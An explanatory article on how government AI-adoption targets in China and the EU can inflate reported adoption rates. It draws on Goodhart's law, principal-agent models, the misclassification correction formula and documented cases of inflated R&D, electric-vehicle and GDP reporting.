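# Measuring real AI adoption when governments set adoption targets

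## Adoption targets and degrees of AI use

An AI adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or processes that count as using artificial intelligence. Ministries, statistical agencies and researchers publish these rates, and governments have begun to set targets for them. Figures for the same country can differ widely. In August 2026, Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) put the share of larger Chinese manufacturers using AI at just over 30%. In December, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that the penetration rate of AI in China's key industries had passed 80%, based on data from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency. Each figure may be accurate, so a forecaster who wants to know how far AI has entered factories, mines and farms needs to find out what each one counts.

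### What the targets count

China's main targets come from AI Plus, a policy that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in August 2025 as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It calls for "new-generation intelligent terminals" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Terminals are devices people use to reach digital services, such as phones, and agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. "Penetration rate" translates *pujilü*, which means roughly how widespread something is. The Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), applies the term to terminals, agents "and other applications". The English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology omits "and other applications", as does China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI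 Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), the summary on the government's English website.

The document doesn't say how to measure the targets, as the United States Studies Centre in Sydney also noted, and readers have interpreted them differently. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took the 70% as the share of people who would use AI as they now use mobile payments. Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025) omitted the devices and gave 70% as the penetration rate of "AI technology". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article for the German research institute MERICS, treats the numbers as aspirations that signal to officials and firms where Beijing wants their effort, which would explain why the document has no formula.

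The most natural reading of "terminals" leans towards consumer goods. The State Council's list of terminals, in its chapter on consumption, includes connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home devices and wearables. A commentary in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2025) described the terminals as connected cars, AI phones and smart-home devices, and called the 70% an optimistic estimate. In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and two other agencies issued a national standard for grading how intelligent a terminal is. According to SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026), the standard's first seven product types are phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones.

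A stricter count is possible, since robots and vehicles also work in warehouses and the State Council also asks transport and logistics firms to use terminals and agents. But the easier count is rising regardless of whether factories adopt AI. 朱 and 张 (2026), in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*, reported an NDRC official's forecast that AI phones and computers would outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. As owners replace their old devices, the share of AI devices in use will rise too. China could pass 70% on that count with little change in how it makes steel or mines coal.

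The NDRC's 80% does not show that the country has already met the target. The official used a different word from the target's, *shentoulü*, though both are translated as "penetration rate", and applied it to "key industries". *人工智能赋能千行百业（开局之年看规划落实进度条）* (吴, 2026), in the *People's Daily*, gives a third figure, a *pujilü* above 50% for generative AI, alongside a count of more than 700 million users. Since 700 million is about half of the country's 1.4 billion people, this rate must be a share of people.

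Local governments have copied the target without fixing its flaws. Chongqing, a large industrial municipality in the south-west, brought the 70% forward to 2026 and set 80% for 2027 in 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). A draft of its five-year plan, 重庆市发展和改革委员会's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划*, gives 2025 levels for indicators including AI companies (89), high-quality datasets (340) and innovation platforms (53). For the penetration rate of terminals and agents, it sets a 2030 target of 90% but has only a dash for 2025. The adopted version, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), keeps the 90% target. Without a starting level, an outsider cannot tell how much of the 90% would be new.

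Chinese planners know how to define such a rate. *5G 应用发展主要指标*, an official annex of targets for the 5G mobile network standard, includes a column defining each indicator. The rate for individuals is the number of 5G phone users divided by the population, with a target of 40%. The rate for industry is the share of large industrial firms that apply 5G in production or operations, with a target of 35%. The industry definition doesn't specify how much a firm must do with 5G to count, but an auditor could at least check the rate.

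The closest counterpart to AI Plus for factories is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), written by MIIT and seven other agencies. Its goals for 2027 include 1,000 industrial agents, 100 industrial datasets, 500 typical application scenarios and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. These are much closer to physical production than a phone is. They are also totals with no denominator, so the country could meet them all even if the typical plant did not change.

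The European Union's target has a clear denominator, EU enterprises, but its numerator includes more than AI users. Under the Digital Decade programme, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in December 2022, at least 75% of EU enterprises should use at least one of cloud computing services, big data or AI by 2030. A firm that keeps its accounts on cloud software and has no AI counts towards the 75%, so measuring AI adoption requires a separate figure for AI.

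### Five steps from access to reorganisation

"Uses AI" covers many different situations, which a five-step ladder helps distinguish. The last column of the table is the most useful test because it covers consequences rather than what the firm has bought.

| Step | What the firm does | What happens if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | It holds licences, or owns equipment with AI functions that nobody needs to use | Nothing |
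| 2. Trial | A team tests AI for a limited time beside the existing method | The test ends and work goes on |
| 3. Regular use in one task | People or machines use AI for the same task week after week | Someone does the task another way, with some inconvenience |
| 4. Integration in a production process | The process routinely acts on what the AI produces | Output, cost, quality or staffing changes |
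| 5. Reorganisation around AI | The firm has changed jobs, layout, stocks or products to suit the AI | The plant cannot run in its present form |

Genuine integration begins at step 4, where the AI runs regularly in a production process and removing it would change output, cost, quality or staffing. Adoption is nominal when a firm reports, buys or installs AI that changes little or nothing about how it produces. The term does not imply dishonesty, because a firm on step 1 that ticks "yes" on a form may be answering the question correctly as worded.

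Some common cases are hard to classify. A face-recognition gate at a factory entrance runs constantly, which puts it on step 3. But if it breaks, a guard checks badges and the factory makes as many parts as before. The gate is therefore nominal adoption for production, although it works more reliably than many ambitious projects.

A company with an office chatbot can be on any of the lower three steps, depending on whether staff ignore it, experiment with it or use it every morning to draft quotations. The company can also move gradually to a higher step as its use of the tool grows. 吴 describes a student intern at a Guangdong glass company who built an automatic order-generation system from an office spreadsheet program and an agent. The company is on step 3 if the system only saves a clerk some typing. It is on step 4 if the orders pass straight into the production plan and nobody could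 now handle the volume by hand. An outsider would need to visit the company to know which step it is on.

A camera that inspects parts belongs on step 4 when an arm removes every part the software fails and no inspector checks again. Without the camera, the firm would have to hire inspectors or ship more defects. If inspectors still check every part after the camera does, the firm is only trialling it. It can also be hard to tell whether an inspection system counts as AI. Older machine vision compares parts with fixed limits set by an engineer, while newer systems learn from pictures of good and bad parts, but the two can look identical on the line. MIIT's plan promotes machine-vision inspection, so a factory with ten-year-old cameras could relabel them as AI.

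A plant where AI sets the schedule is on step 4 if its lines follow that schedule. It is on step 5 if it has also cut its stocks, rearranged its shifts and started taking rush orders it used to refuse. If the planner rewrites the schedule most mornings, the system is still on trial, no matter how long ago the firm bought it. A log of overrides would be better evidence of the plant's step than any questionnaire.

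Driverless haulage is easier to judge. 吴 reports that at a lithium mine in the Kunlun mountains, a transport team leader monitors the position, speed and status of more than 50 driverless trucks from a control hall. Without the system the mine would need drivers, so it is at least at step 4. Whether it has reached step 5 depends on details 吴 doesn't give, such as whether the mine has redesigned its roads and shifts.

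### Share of firms, weights and depth of use

An adoption rate usually measures only whether a firm uses AI, not the depth of use, meaning how much of the firm's work AI does. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag distinguishes formal use, which a firm builds into its production processes, from informal use by workers as they see fit. Goldschlag points out that the share of tasks involving AI can vary enormously within both.

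In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in producing goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The reported adoption rate jumped from 10% to 17% because the new wording covered uses such as office chatbots. Among firms that use AI, 10% use it to replace tasks, and 71% of those firms say it affects a "small number" of tasks. AI has therefore replaced more than a few tasks at about 3% of AI-using firms. Depth of use also includes support for workers, since 44% of AI-using firms use AI to help workers with tasks they keep, and some of that support may matter a great deal to output.

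The other choice is how to weight firms. Suppose a district has ten manufacturers with 1,000 workers and 200 million yuan of annual revenue between them, and that revenue stands for output:

- Firm A has 600 workers and 140 million yuan of revenue. AI inspects parts and schedules work on lines that make a fifth of its output.
- Firm B has 200 workers, 28 million yuan of revenue and no AI.
- Eight workshops have 25 workers and 4 million yuan of revenue each. Six of them have an office chatbot, and the other two have nothing.

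| What counts as adoption | Share of firms | Weighted by employment | Weighted by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| Genuine integration | 10% | 60% | 70% |

All six numbers describe the same district on the same day. The firm-weighted rate measures how common AI is among businesses, so a workshop of 25 counts as much as a plant of 600. Weighting by employment gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI, which people easily mistake for the share of workers who use it. Weighting by output comes closest to what a growth forecaster wants, but it still attributes all of Firm A's output to AI. Only a fifth of that output passes through the AI-run lines, so the share of the district's output that does is 14%.

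In the example, nine of the ten firms lack genuine integration, and six of those nine count as adopters under the loose definition. The false-positive rate, the share of firms without genuine integration that are counted as adopters, is therefore 67%. Any correction of official figures requires this rate.

Leaving out small firms also changes the adoption rate. China's figure of just over 30% covers only above-scale firms, which are large enough that they must file regular statistical returns. Xinhua gives the threshold as 20 million yuan in annual revenue. In the imaginary district, only A and B would qualify. The adoption rate would then be 50% for both any use and genuine integration, which is lower than before for any use and five times as high for genuine integration. Goldschlag finds that AI use in the United States is more common among large and young firms. Where that pattern holds,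 a rate for large firms will overstate how common AI use is among all firms, though it may still be a fair guide to the share of output from firms that use AI.

### Why the upper steps matter to a forecast

Transformative deployment, meaning integration wide and deep enough to change the growth of a whole sector or economy, depends on steps 4 and 5. A company can give every employee a licence in an afternoon, but integrating AI into a production process takes longer because it requires usable data, machines that can act on the software's output, and managers willing to let them do so. Reorganising a plant takes longer still. Most targets count activity on the lower steps, where numbers can rise quickly and where firms and officials have reasons to push them up, as the next section explains.

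Low levels of AI use carry some information, because a firm seldom integrates a technology it has never tried. But the proportion of firms that progress to deeper use may not stay constant. Early adopters may have had the best uses for AI, and firms that join to satisfy a target may have none in mind. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Xinhua, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to lead because the gains there are easy to quantify. If that is right, AI use could deepen in these industries while the national average barely changed, and a forecaster who dismissed every official number as inflated would miss the change.

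Arcesati suggests that higher productivity per worker in each industry would be a better sign of success than the number of robots deployed. The imaginary district shows why a count of adopters is a poor substitute. The district could get from 70% adoption to 100% most quickly by giving chatbots to Firm B and the last two workshops, but the share of output that passes through an AI-run process would stay at 14%.

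## How a target distorts what firms report

Firms can hand out chatbots to meet a target and still report their adoption truthfully, but this makes the adoption rate a worse guide to production. Social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s, and economists later worked out when it is a mistake to reward the part of a job that is easy to measure.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

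The British economist Charles Goodhart encountered the problem in monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks were also starting to set money supply targets. Goodhart (2018) recalls in *Goodhart's law* that each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures that had become targets seemed to be the worst affected.

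Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart meant this as a throwaway line and had only limited observations to support it. Strathern restated it in 1997 in the more familiar form, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target.

The original wording is more useful here because it concerns a relationship between two things. Goldschlag notes that US firms that use AI tend to have higher labour productivity. If a target led less productive firms to report using AI, that relationship would weaken, even if AI still helped its genuine users just as much. A forecast that relied on the relationship from before the target would then overestimate growth.

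Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more likely it is to corrupt the activity it measures. In one of Campbell's examples, Soviet factories with a target for total weight made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, while those with a target for the number of items made the smallest nails. The output figures could be accurate even though customers got the wrong nails. An AI target could do similar damage if a plant moved its engineers from a useful repair to a chatbot that nobody wanted.

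Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than vote counts, even though vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while officials had made little use of the census. By the same reasoning, a lightly checked statistic that no official has to improve may be a better guide to AI use than a carefully checked one used to decide promotions.

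### Rewarding only what is measurable

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, agents can also manipulate the measure itself, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

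A ministry with an adoption target has a similar problem. It can count the firms that report AI, but it can't easily observe the months of work that integration takes. Suppose that the ministry can measure one task out of two and that the agent doesn't mind risk. The model then gives the best reward for each unit of measured effort:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the ministry of a little more measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. d is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive it from the agent's costs as C₁₂/C₂₂. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of extra unmeasured effort rises as the agent does more of it.

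Suppose an hour spent installing and reporting AI is worth 1 to the ministry, and an hour spent integrating it into production is worth 3. If each extra hour of installing and reporting takes a quarter of an hour from integration, the best reward is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. If it takes half an hour, the best reward is −0.5, and the ministry should discourage installation drives. But installation might make integration easier, perhaps by getting staff used to the software. If each extra hour of installing and reporting increases the time firms spend on integration, the best reward is above 1. Whether a target helps therefore depends heavily on whether installing AI leads firms towards integration or distracts them from it.

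Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best bonus for measured work can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured work is essential and all the work draws on the same limited effort, the owner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. The builder will still do a reasonable amount of work for that price and will divide it as the owner asks. With a bonus, the builder would put all of that effort into speed.

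This result probably applies less to a private manufacturer than to a local official. The manufacturer keeps the profit from integrating AI well, so it has a reason to do the unmeasured work whatever the ministry rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that strong incentives for measured output suit agents who own the long-term gains from their work, because those gains balance the incentives. An official whose career depends on the adoption rate lacks that balance, as does a manager who expects to move on before an AI project produces gains.

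### Five ways to raise the rate

A published adoption rate can exceed the share of firms with genuine integration for at least five reasons, and different people gain from each.

| Mechanism | Who gains most | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| False answers: a firm without AI reports some | The firm, if a grant depends on the answer, and the local official who has a target to meet | A false record |
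| Relabelling: a firm calls its old automation AI | The vendor, who can sell an old product under a new name, and the firm, which avoids buying a new one | Real equipment under a doubtful name |
| Buying or installing without using | The vendor, and the firm if a subsidy covers the cost | Genuine invoices and equipment |
| Flattering denominator: an agency divides by a favourable group of firms | The ministry or local government that publishes the rate | True answers and correct arithmetic |
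| Selective asking: a survey reaches mostly likely users | The ministry, official or vendor that runs the survey | True answers from unusual firms |

An auditor who compares firms' answers with their documents can catch false answers but will miss most other distortions. Relabelling is the hardest to judge. Suppose a chemical plant has used the same software for years to keep a reactor at the right temperature, and the vendor renames it "intelligent control" in an update. A manager who then reports using AI may believe it, and the answer may be correct under a loose definition. An auditor would need to know how the software works, which the invoice won't show.

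A reader can often spot a flattering denominator from the label on the figure. The 80% that Xinhua reported was for "key industries", and an agency can raise such a rate by choosing industries that already use a lot of AI. Selective sampling is harder to spot because the result may just be labelled "firms". Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms belong to a government pilot programme, and 80% of the pilot firms and 10% of the others have genuinely integrated AI. The true rate is 17%, but a survey of 100 pilot firms and 100 others would give 45% even if every firm answered truthfully.

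The ministry that set the target may not be a reliable check on distorted reporting, because, as Goodhart points out, authorities often want to show that they have met their targets. They may change their own behaviour, or do nothing when they see others manipulating the result, so that they can claim success. A ministry also needs accurate figures for planning, so it has reasons both to accept inflated figures and to correct them. Local officials, who sit between the ministry and the firms, need accurate figures less than the ministry does and have more to lose if the figures are low.

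### Correcting a reported rate

False answers, relabelling and unused purchases have the same effect on the arithmetic, since each adds firms without genuine integration to the count of adopters. A forecaster can correct for them with a short formula. Let R be the reported adoption rate and A the true rate of genuine integration. Let s be the share of genuine adopters who report their AI, and f the false-positive rate. Then:

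R = A·s + (1 − A)·f

The first part is the genuine adopters who say so, and the second is the other firms that count as adopters anyway. Solving for the true rate gives:

A = (R − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for tests that sometimes give the wrong result. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In medical terms, s is the test's sensitivity and f is one minus its specificity.

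Suppose that 34% of firms report AI and that 95% of genuine adopters report it. The true rate depends heavily on f:

| False-positive rate (f) | True rate (A) | Share of reported adopters that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 100% |
| 10% | 28% | 79% |
| 25% | 13% | 36% |

The false-positive rate matters this much because most firms in the example are not genuine adopters, so wrongly counting even a small fraction of them as adopters adds many firms to the total.

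A change in f can also create false growth. If the true rate stays at 25% and s at 95%, but f rises from 5% to 15% after the government announces a target, the reported rate rises from 27.5% to 35%. A forecaster who assumed that f was still 5% would conclude that genuine integration had grown from 25% to 33%, even though no factory had changed how it worked. An inflated series reliably shows the trend only if s and f stay roughly constant, and a new target is a reason to expect them to change.

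Forecasters seldom know s and f and have to estimate them, ideally by visiting a sample of firms and comparing what they find with what the firms reported. Edwards and colleagues show how uncertain the corrected rate can be. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from f, because the study that checked the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. A forecaster who had visited only 32 factories without genuine integration would have much the same problem.

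Without such visits, a forecaster can still try a range of plausible values and discard the impossible ones. If 34% of firms report AI and genuine adopters are more likely to report it than others, f can't be above 34%, because a higher f would make the true rate negative. The check is much weaker at a reported rate of 80%, where it rules out only values of f above 80%. If f equals s, genuine adopters and other firms are equally likely to report AI, so the reported rate carries no information about the true one.

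The correction also becomes more sensitive to errors in f as f approaches s. In the imaginary district, 70% of firms used some AI and the false-positive rate was 67%. If every genuine adopter reports adoption, the formula gives the correct rate of 10%. A forecaster who guessed that f was 60% would get 25%.

The formula can't correct for a denominator that inflates the adoption rate or for selective choice of which firms to ask, because A describes only the firms behind R. It can also give misleading comparisons between provinces or industries, since s and f may differ between them. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate corrections for groups with different error rates. For example, a province that ties promotions to AI adoption may need a higher f than its neighbour.

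### The cost of faking

The size of f depends partly on how easily a firm can look like an adopter. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would naturally behave and in how easily they can improve their appearance. As the stakes rise, or as appearances become easier to manipulate, an observer learns more about people's skill at gaming the measure and less about their natural behaviour. Under a strict target, a ranking of firms by reported AI use may therefore partly reflect how good they are at appearing to use AI.

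Indicators of AI use can therefore be ranked by how much they cost to fake. Ticking a box on a form costs almost nothing. A software licence costs something, and an industrial robot costs much more. Running the robot on real parts for a year also takes electricity, materials and maintenance. A firm is even less likely to rearrange its shifts and stocks around a system it doesn't need. Each step up the ranking excludes some firms that have no use for AI but want to be counted as adopters.

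The cost to the person faking AI use affects how far usage records can be trusted. Even accurate records can mislead when someone else pays. For example, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Amazon employees who reportedly ran AI on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard.

Subsidies can upset the ranking in the same way. A firm that bought a 300,000-yuan robot with a 30% subsidy and never used it would lose 210,000 yuan, so few firms would buy one for show. But if owning the robot also qualified the firm for a 250,000-yuan "smart factory" award, the firm would gain 40,000 yuan even if nobody unpacked the robot. Some buyers would still use theirs, but sales figures would no longer distinguish them from the rest. To use sales as evidence, a forecaster would have to add up every payment that depends on the purchase, including any private rebate from the vendor.

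Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who could already see them. An indicator that researchers have used for years may therefore become less reliable when a ministry starts to reward firms for it, even if nobody changes how the data are collected.

### Underreporting and learning

Firms also report less AI than they use. Managers may not know what their staff do with chatbots, and some firms keep successful uses secret from competitors. Goldschlag adds that workers may not realise that their specialised software contains AI. Each of these lowers s when the unreported use is genuine integration. With a reported rate of 34% and f at 10%, the true rate is higher than the reported rate whenever s is below about 81%. If s were 60%, the true rate would be 48%.

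For factories and mines, embedded AI is a more important form of underreporting than employees' secret use of chatbots. If AI in a machine's controller reduces scrap, a firm that doesn't report it is wrongly left out of the count. A firm whose only AI use is an employee secretly drafting emails with a chatbot is correctly left out, because that isn't genuine integration under the strict definition.

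A target may reduce underreporting as well as encourage exaggeration, because some firms will find AI they already have when officials ask them to look. If 25% of firms use AI and 5% of non-users report using it (f), a rise from 65% to 95% in the share of users that report it (s) would lift the reported rate from 20% to 27.5%. This growth is also false, since actual use hasn't changed, but the later figure is closer to the true rate. An analyst who saw only the increase could not tell whether firms had found AI they already used or relabelled other tools as AI.

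Nominal adoption can also become real. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed about the Amazon case, criticised the incentive but said that most people won't try something new without one. A firm that buys an inspection system to please an official may later find that it works. Disappointing early results don't rule this out. In Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, almost half of the companies in a survey of 205 executives reported lower returns than they expected, which could reflect wasted purchases or projects that need more time.

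Learning of this kind may not show up in the headline figure. If the true rate is 25% and f is 15%, about 11% of all firms are nominal adopters, and the reported rate of 35% already includes them. If a fifth of them integrate their AI over the next year, the true rate rises by more than two percentage points while the reported rate stays at 35%.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sets out conditions under which a distorted measure still tracks real progress. It treats the measure as the sum of the true goal and an error. In the "benign" case, both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. Suppose that provinces compete on the number of AI projects they report, and that real projects and errors are independent, with the variance of real projects twice that of the errors. Among provinces above a very high cut-off, raising the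 cut-off by 30 projects would raise the expected number of real projects per province by about 20. But within that group, the correlation between reported and real projects falls towards zero. An observer could conclude that the leading provinces have more AI than the others, but not which of the leaders has the most.

The result reverses if a few exaggerations are enormous and the provinces with the least AI exaggerate most. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's model, the expected amount of real AI then falls towards zero as the reported score rises. The model applies to scores with no upper limit, such as project counts, and not directly to percentages. Forecasters can still use audits to check how exaggeration is distributed. High scores deserve some weight if audits find many small exaggerations, but there is reason to distrust the highest scores if a few places account for most of the excess.

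## Documented cases of inflated reporting

Researchers and inspectors have measured exaggeration in tax returns, vehicle sales, growth statistics and company reports. The tax, vehicle and growth cases come from Chinese policies that rewarded reported figures long before AI targets existed. They give forecasters a better basis than guesswork for estimating the false-positive rate. Company claims about AI are a closer parallel to AI adoption, but researchers have measured their accuracy less well.

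### Research spending at a tax threshold

China's InnoCom programme gave high-tech firms a lower corporate income tax rate if they spent enough on research and development (R&D). Before 2008, a firm that spent more than 5% of its revenue on R&D could qualify for a rate of 15% instead of 33%. In 2008 the government cut the normal rate to 25% and replaced the single threshold with three: 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales of 50 to 200 million, and 3% for larger firms.

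The lower tax rate applied to all of a firm's profit, so a firm that barely reached the threshold still saved a lot. Suppose a firm has 300 million yuan of revenue, 30 million yuan of profit and R&D equal to 2.9% of revenue. Another 300,000 yuan of R&D would take it to the 3% threshold and save it about 3 million yuan in tax. If the firm gets there by moving 300,000 yuan of travel costs into the R&D column, it gets the saving at almost no cost.

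Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Their method looks for bunching, meaning an unusual number of firms at or just above a threshold:

1. They counted the firms at each ratio of R&D to revenue. Without a threshold, the counts should fall smoothly as the ratio rises. Instead there were spikes at 3%, 4% and 6%.
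2. They checked that the tax break caused the spikes. Small firms bunched only at 6%, medium firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, did not bunch until the reform removed that advantage.
3. They estimated what firms would have reported without the tax break. To do this, they fitted a smooth curve to the firms too far from the threshold to respond to it, and extended the curve across the gap. They set the edges of the gap so that the firms missing below the threshold matched the extra firms above it.
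4. They compared the real distribution with the curve. Within the affected range in 2011, average reported R&D was 10% higher than the curve implied for small firms, 17% higher for medium firms and 25% higher for large ones.

These increases could be real research or relabelled expenses. To separate them, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, along with items such as office equipment and business travel. Relabelling moves money from other administrative expenses into R&D, so those expenses fall, whereas doing more research need not reduce them. Other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the thresholds, by 0.8% of sales for large firms, 1.3% for medium firms and 1.4% for small ones. For large firms, the fall was about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Firms in each size group showed no similar fall at the other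 groups' thresholds. Sales didn't dip at the thresholds either, which suggests that firms were not understating revenue to raise their ratio of R&D to sales.

The fall alone can't show how much R&D was relabelled, because firms that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the costs of real research, certification and relabelling. They fitted it to the large firms, which do more than 80% of the R&D. In the fitted model, relabelling accounts for an average of 24.2% of reported R&D, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. The firms with the fewest promising research projects relabel the most. Real R&D also rose by 16.4% for the median firm that responded to the tax break.

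Some of the fall in other expenses has an innocent explanation. A firm that applies for a tax break may go through its books and find research costs that it had filed elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the fall had causes other than relabelling, their main estimates hardly changed. This suggests that the result holds if such causes explain a moderate share of the fall, though the test doesn't measure their actual share.

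Relabelling also made research look less useful than it was. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real R&D raises a firm's productivity by 9%, and they attribute the seemingly low return on reported R&D in China to relabelled spending. Relabelling ordinary software as AI could make AI look less useful in the same way.

The 24% figure may be too low an estimate of inflated reporting for AI adoption, since InnoCom applicants faced a special audit and most firms that report using AI do not. It could also be too high, because few firms save 10% of their profit by reporting AI use. The method also works well for other programmes with a cut-off. If a province rewards factories that spend a set share of revenue on AI, a forecaster could look for a cluster of firms just above that share and a fall in their other software spending at the same point.

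### Phantom buses and a real industry

China's central government paid up to 500,000 yuan for each electric bus and 50,000 yuan for each car, according to the Daily Herald's *China's electric vehicle industry shaken by scandal* (2016). A manufacturer could therefore earn a lot by reporting a bus it never built, even though electric vehicles should be harder to fake than research spending because an inspector can count them.

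In 2016 China's Ministry of Finance investigated 90 manufacturers. Li (2016) reported in *Five NEV swindlers exposed, punished* that the ministry named five that had illegally obtained 1.01 billion yuan in subsidies for 2015 by claiming to have sold 3,547 vehicles that were unfinished or unsold. That is about 285,000 yuan per vehicle. One of the five, Gemsea, had made 25 electric vehicles in the first half of 2015. According to Gardner Web's *China Sanctions 5 Electric-Bus Makers for Falsifying Sales*, it then claimed to have made nearly 3,000 electric buses in December, a month before the subsidy was due to fall.

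Suzhou King Long, which makes Higer buses, had more convincing paperwork. The ministry found that the company had obtained registration papers for 1,683 vehicles that were still unfinished at the end of 2015, the news site Huanqiu reported. A forecaster who compared the company's sales with vehicle registrations would have found that they matched, so only a check on whether the buses were finished could have exposed the fraud. The ministry reclaimed 519 million yuan and fined the company half that amount.

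The size of the fraud depends on what is counted. According to Xu's *China's Government*, the inspection covered 401,000 vehicles, so the 3,547 were less than 1% of them. The share of money was larger because the fraud involved buses, which earned the highest subsidies. The Daily Herald put central subsidies for 2009 to 2015 at 33.4 billion yuan, and the five companies' 1.01 billion was 3% of that. Wang's *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b* (2017) reported that a state audit later found 1.67 billion yuan of cheating. That would be 5% of the same total. The highest estimate, reported in Caixin Global's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017), is 10 billion yuan, or 30%. These percentages are rough, since the estimates may cover different years and kinds of violation.

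Some violations involved real vehicles. Two manufacturers lost subsidy rights over substandard batteries, according to Fortune (2016), and the state auditors also found vehicles and charging posts that nobody was using. An unused bus resembles nominal AI adoption because a count of production or sales would correctly include it, even though it carries no passengers.

China went on to build the world's largest electric-vehicle industry, though a reader of the 2016 headlines might have concluded that its boom was fake. There were already signs of real growth at the time. The Daily Herald noted that China had passed the United States in 2015 as the biggest market by units sold. The leading Chinese maker, BYD, was not among the five companies, and it had buses running in California and taxis in Europe, where customers had no Chinese target to meet.

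Fraud is weak evidence that a subsidised industry will fail, because generous subsidies attract both cheats and serious manufacturers. If a forecaster gives an industry a 50% chance of success, and inspectors would find fraud in 90% of subsidised industries that succeed and 95% of those that fail, finding fraud should lower the forecast only to 49%. The scale of the fraud is stronger evidence than its existence. If 90% of the inspected vehicles had been missing, the boom would have been fake.

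The success of electric vehicles doesn't show that fraud is harmless, since it is only one case and people remember it partly because the industry succeeded. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because most private buyers paid much of a car's price themselves and would notice if it didn't run. When a factory installs a subsidised AI system to please an official, there is no such buyer to notice if it doesn't work.

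### Growth figures and the taxes that should match them

In the late 1990s, China's Communist Party began to judge local officials partly on economic growth, which gave them a numerical target that affects their careers. The statistical bureaus that measure this growth depend on local governments for their budgets and their staff's promotions. China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) knows that this arrangement can inflate local figures and adjusts them before it publishes national GDP.

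*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one that studied R&D) examined whether the adjustment was large enough. From the mid-2000s, the provinces' combined GDP was about 5% higher than the national figure. After 2003, the whole gap on the production side came from industry. On the spending side, local investment was too high by 13% of GDP in 2016, while local consumption almost matched the national figure. The exaggeration was greatest in the parts of the economy that officials most wanted to show growing.

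The gap shows how much the NBS corrected, but not how much it should have corrected. For this, Chen and colleagues needed a number that officials had less reason to inflate, and they chose value-added tax. Local governments had to pass most of this tax to the central government, so inventing revenue would cost them real money. Wei Xiong, an economist who wrote a comment published with the paper, expresses the trade-off as:

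money the province keeps = t × Y − c × Y′

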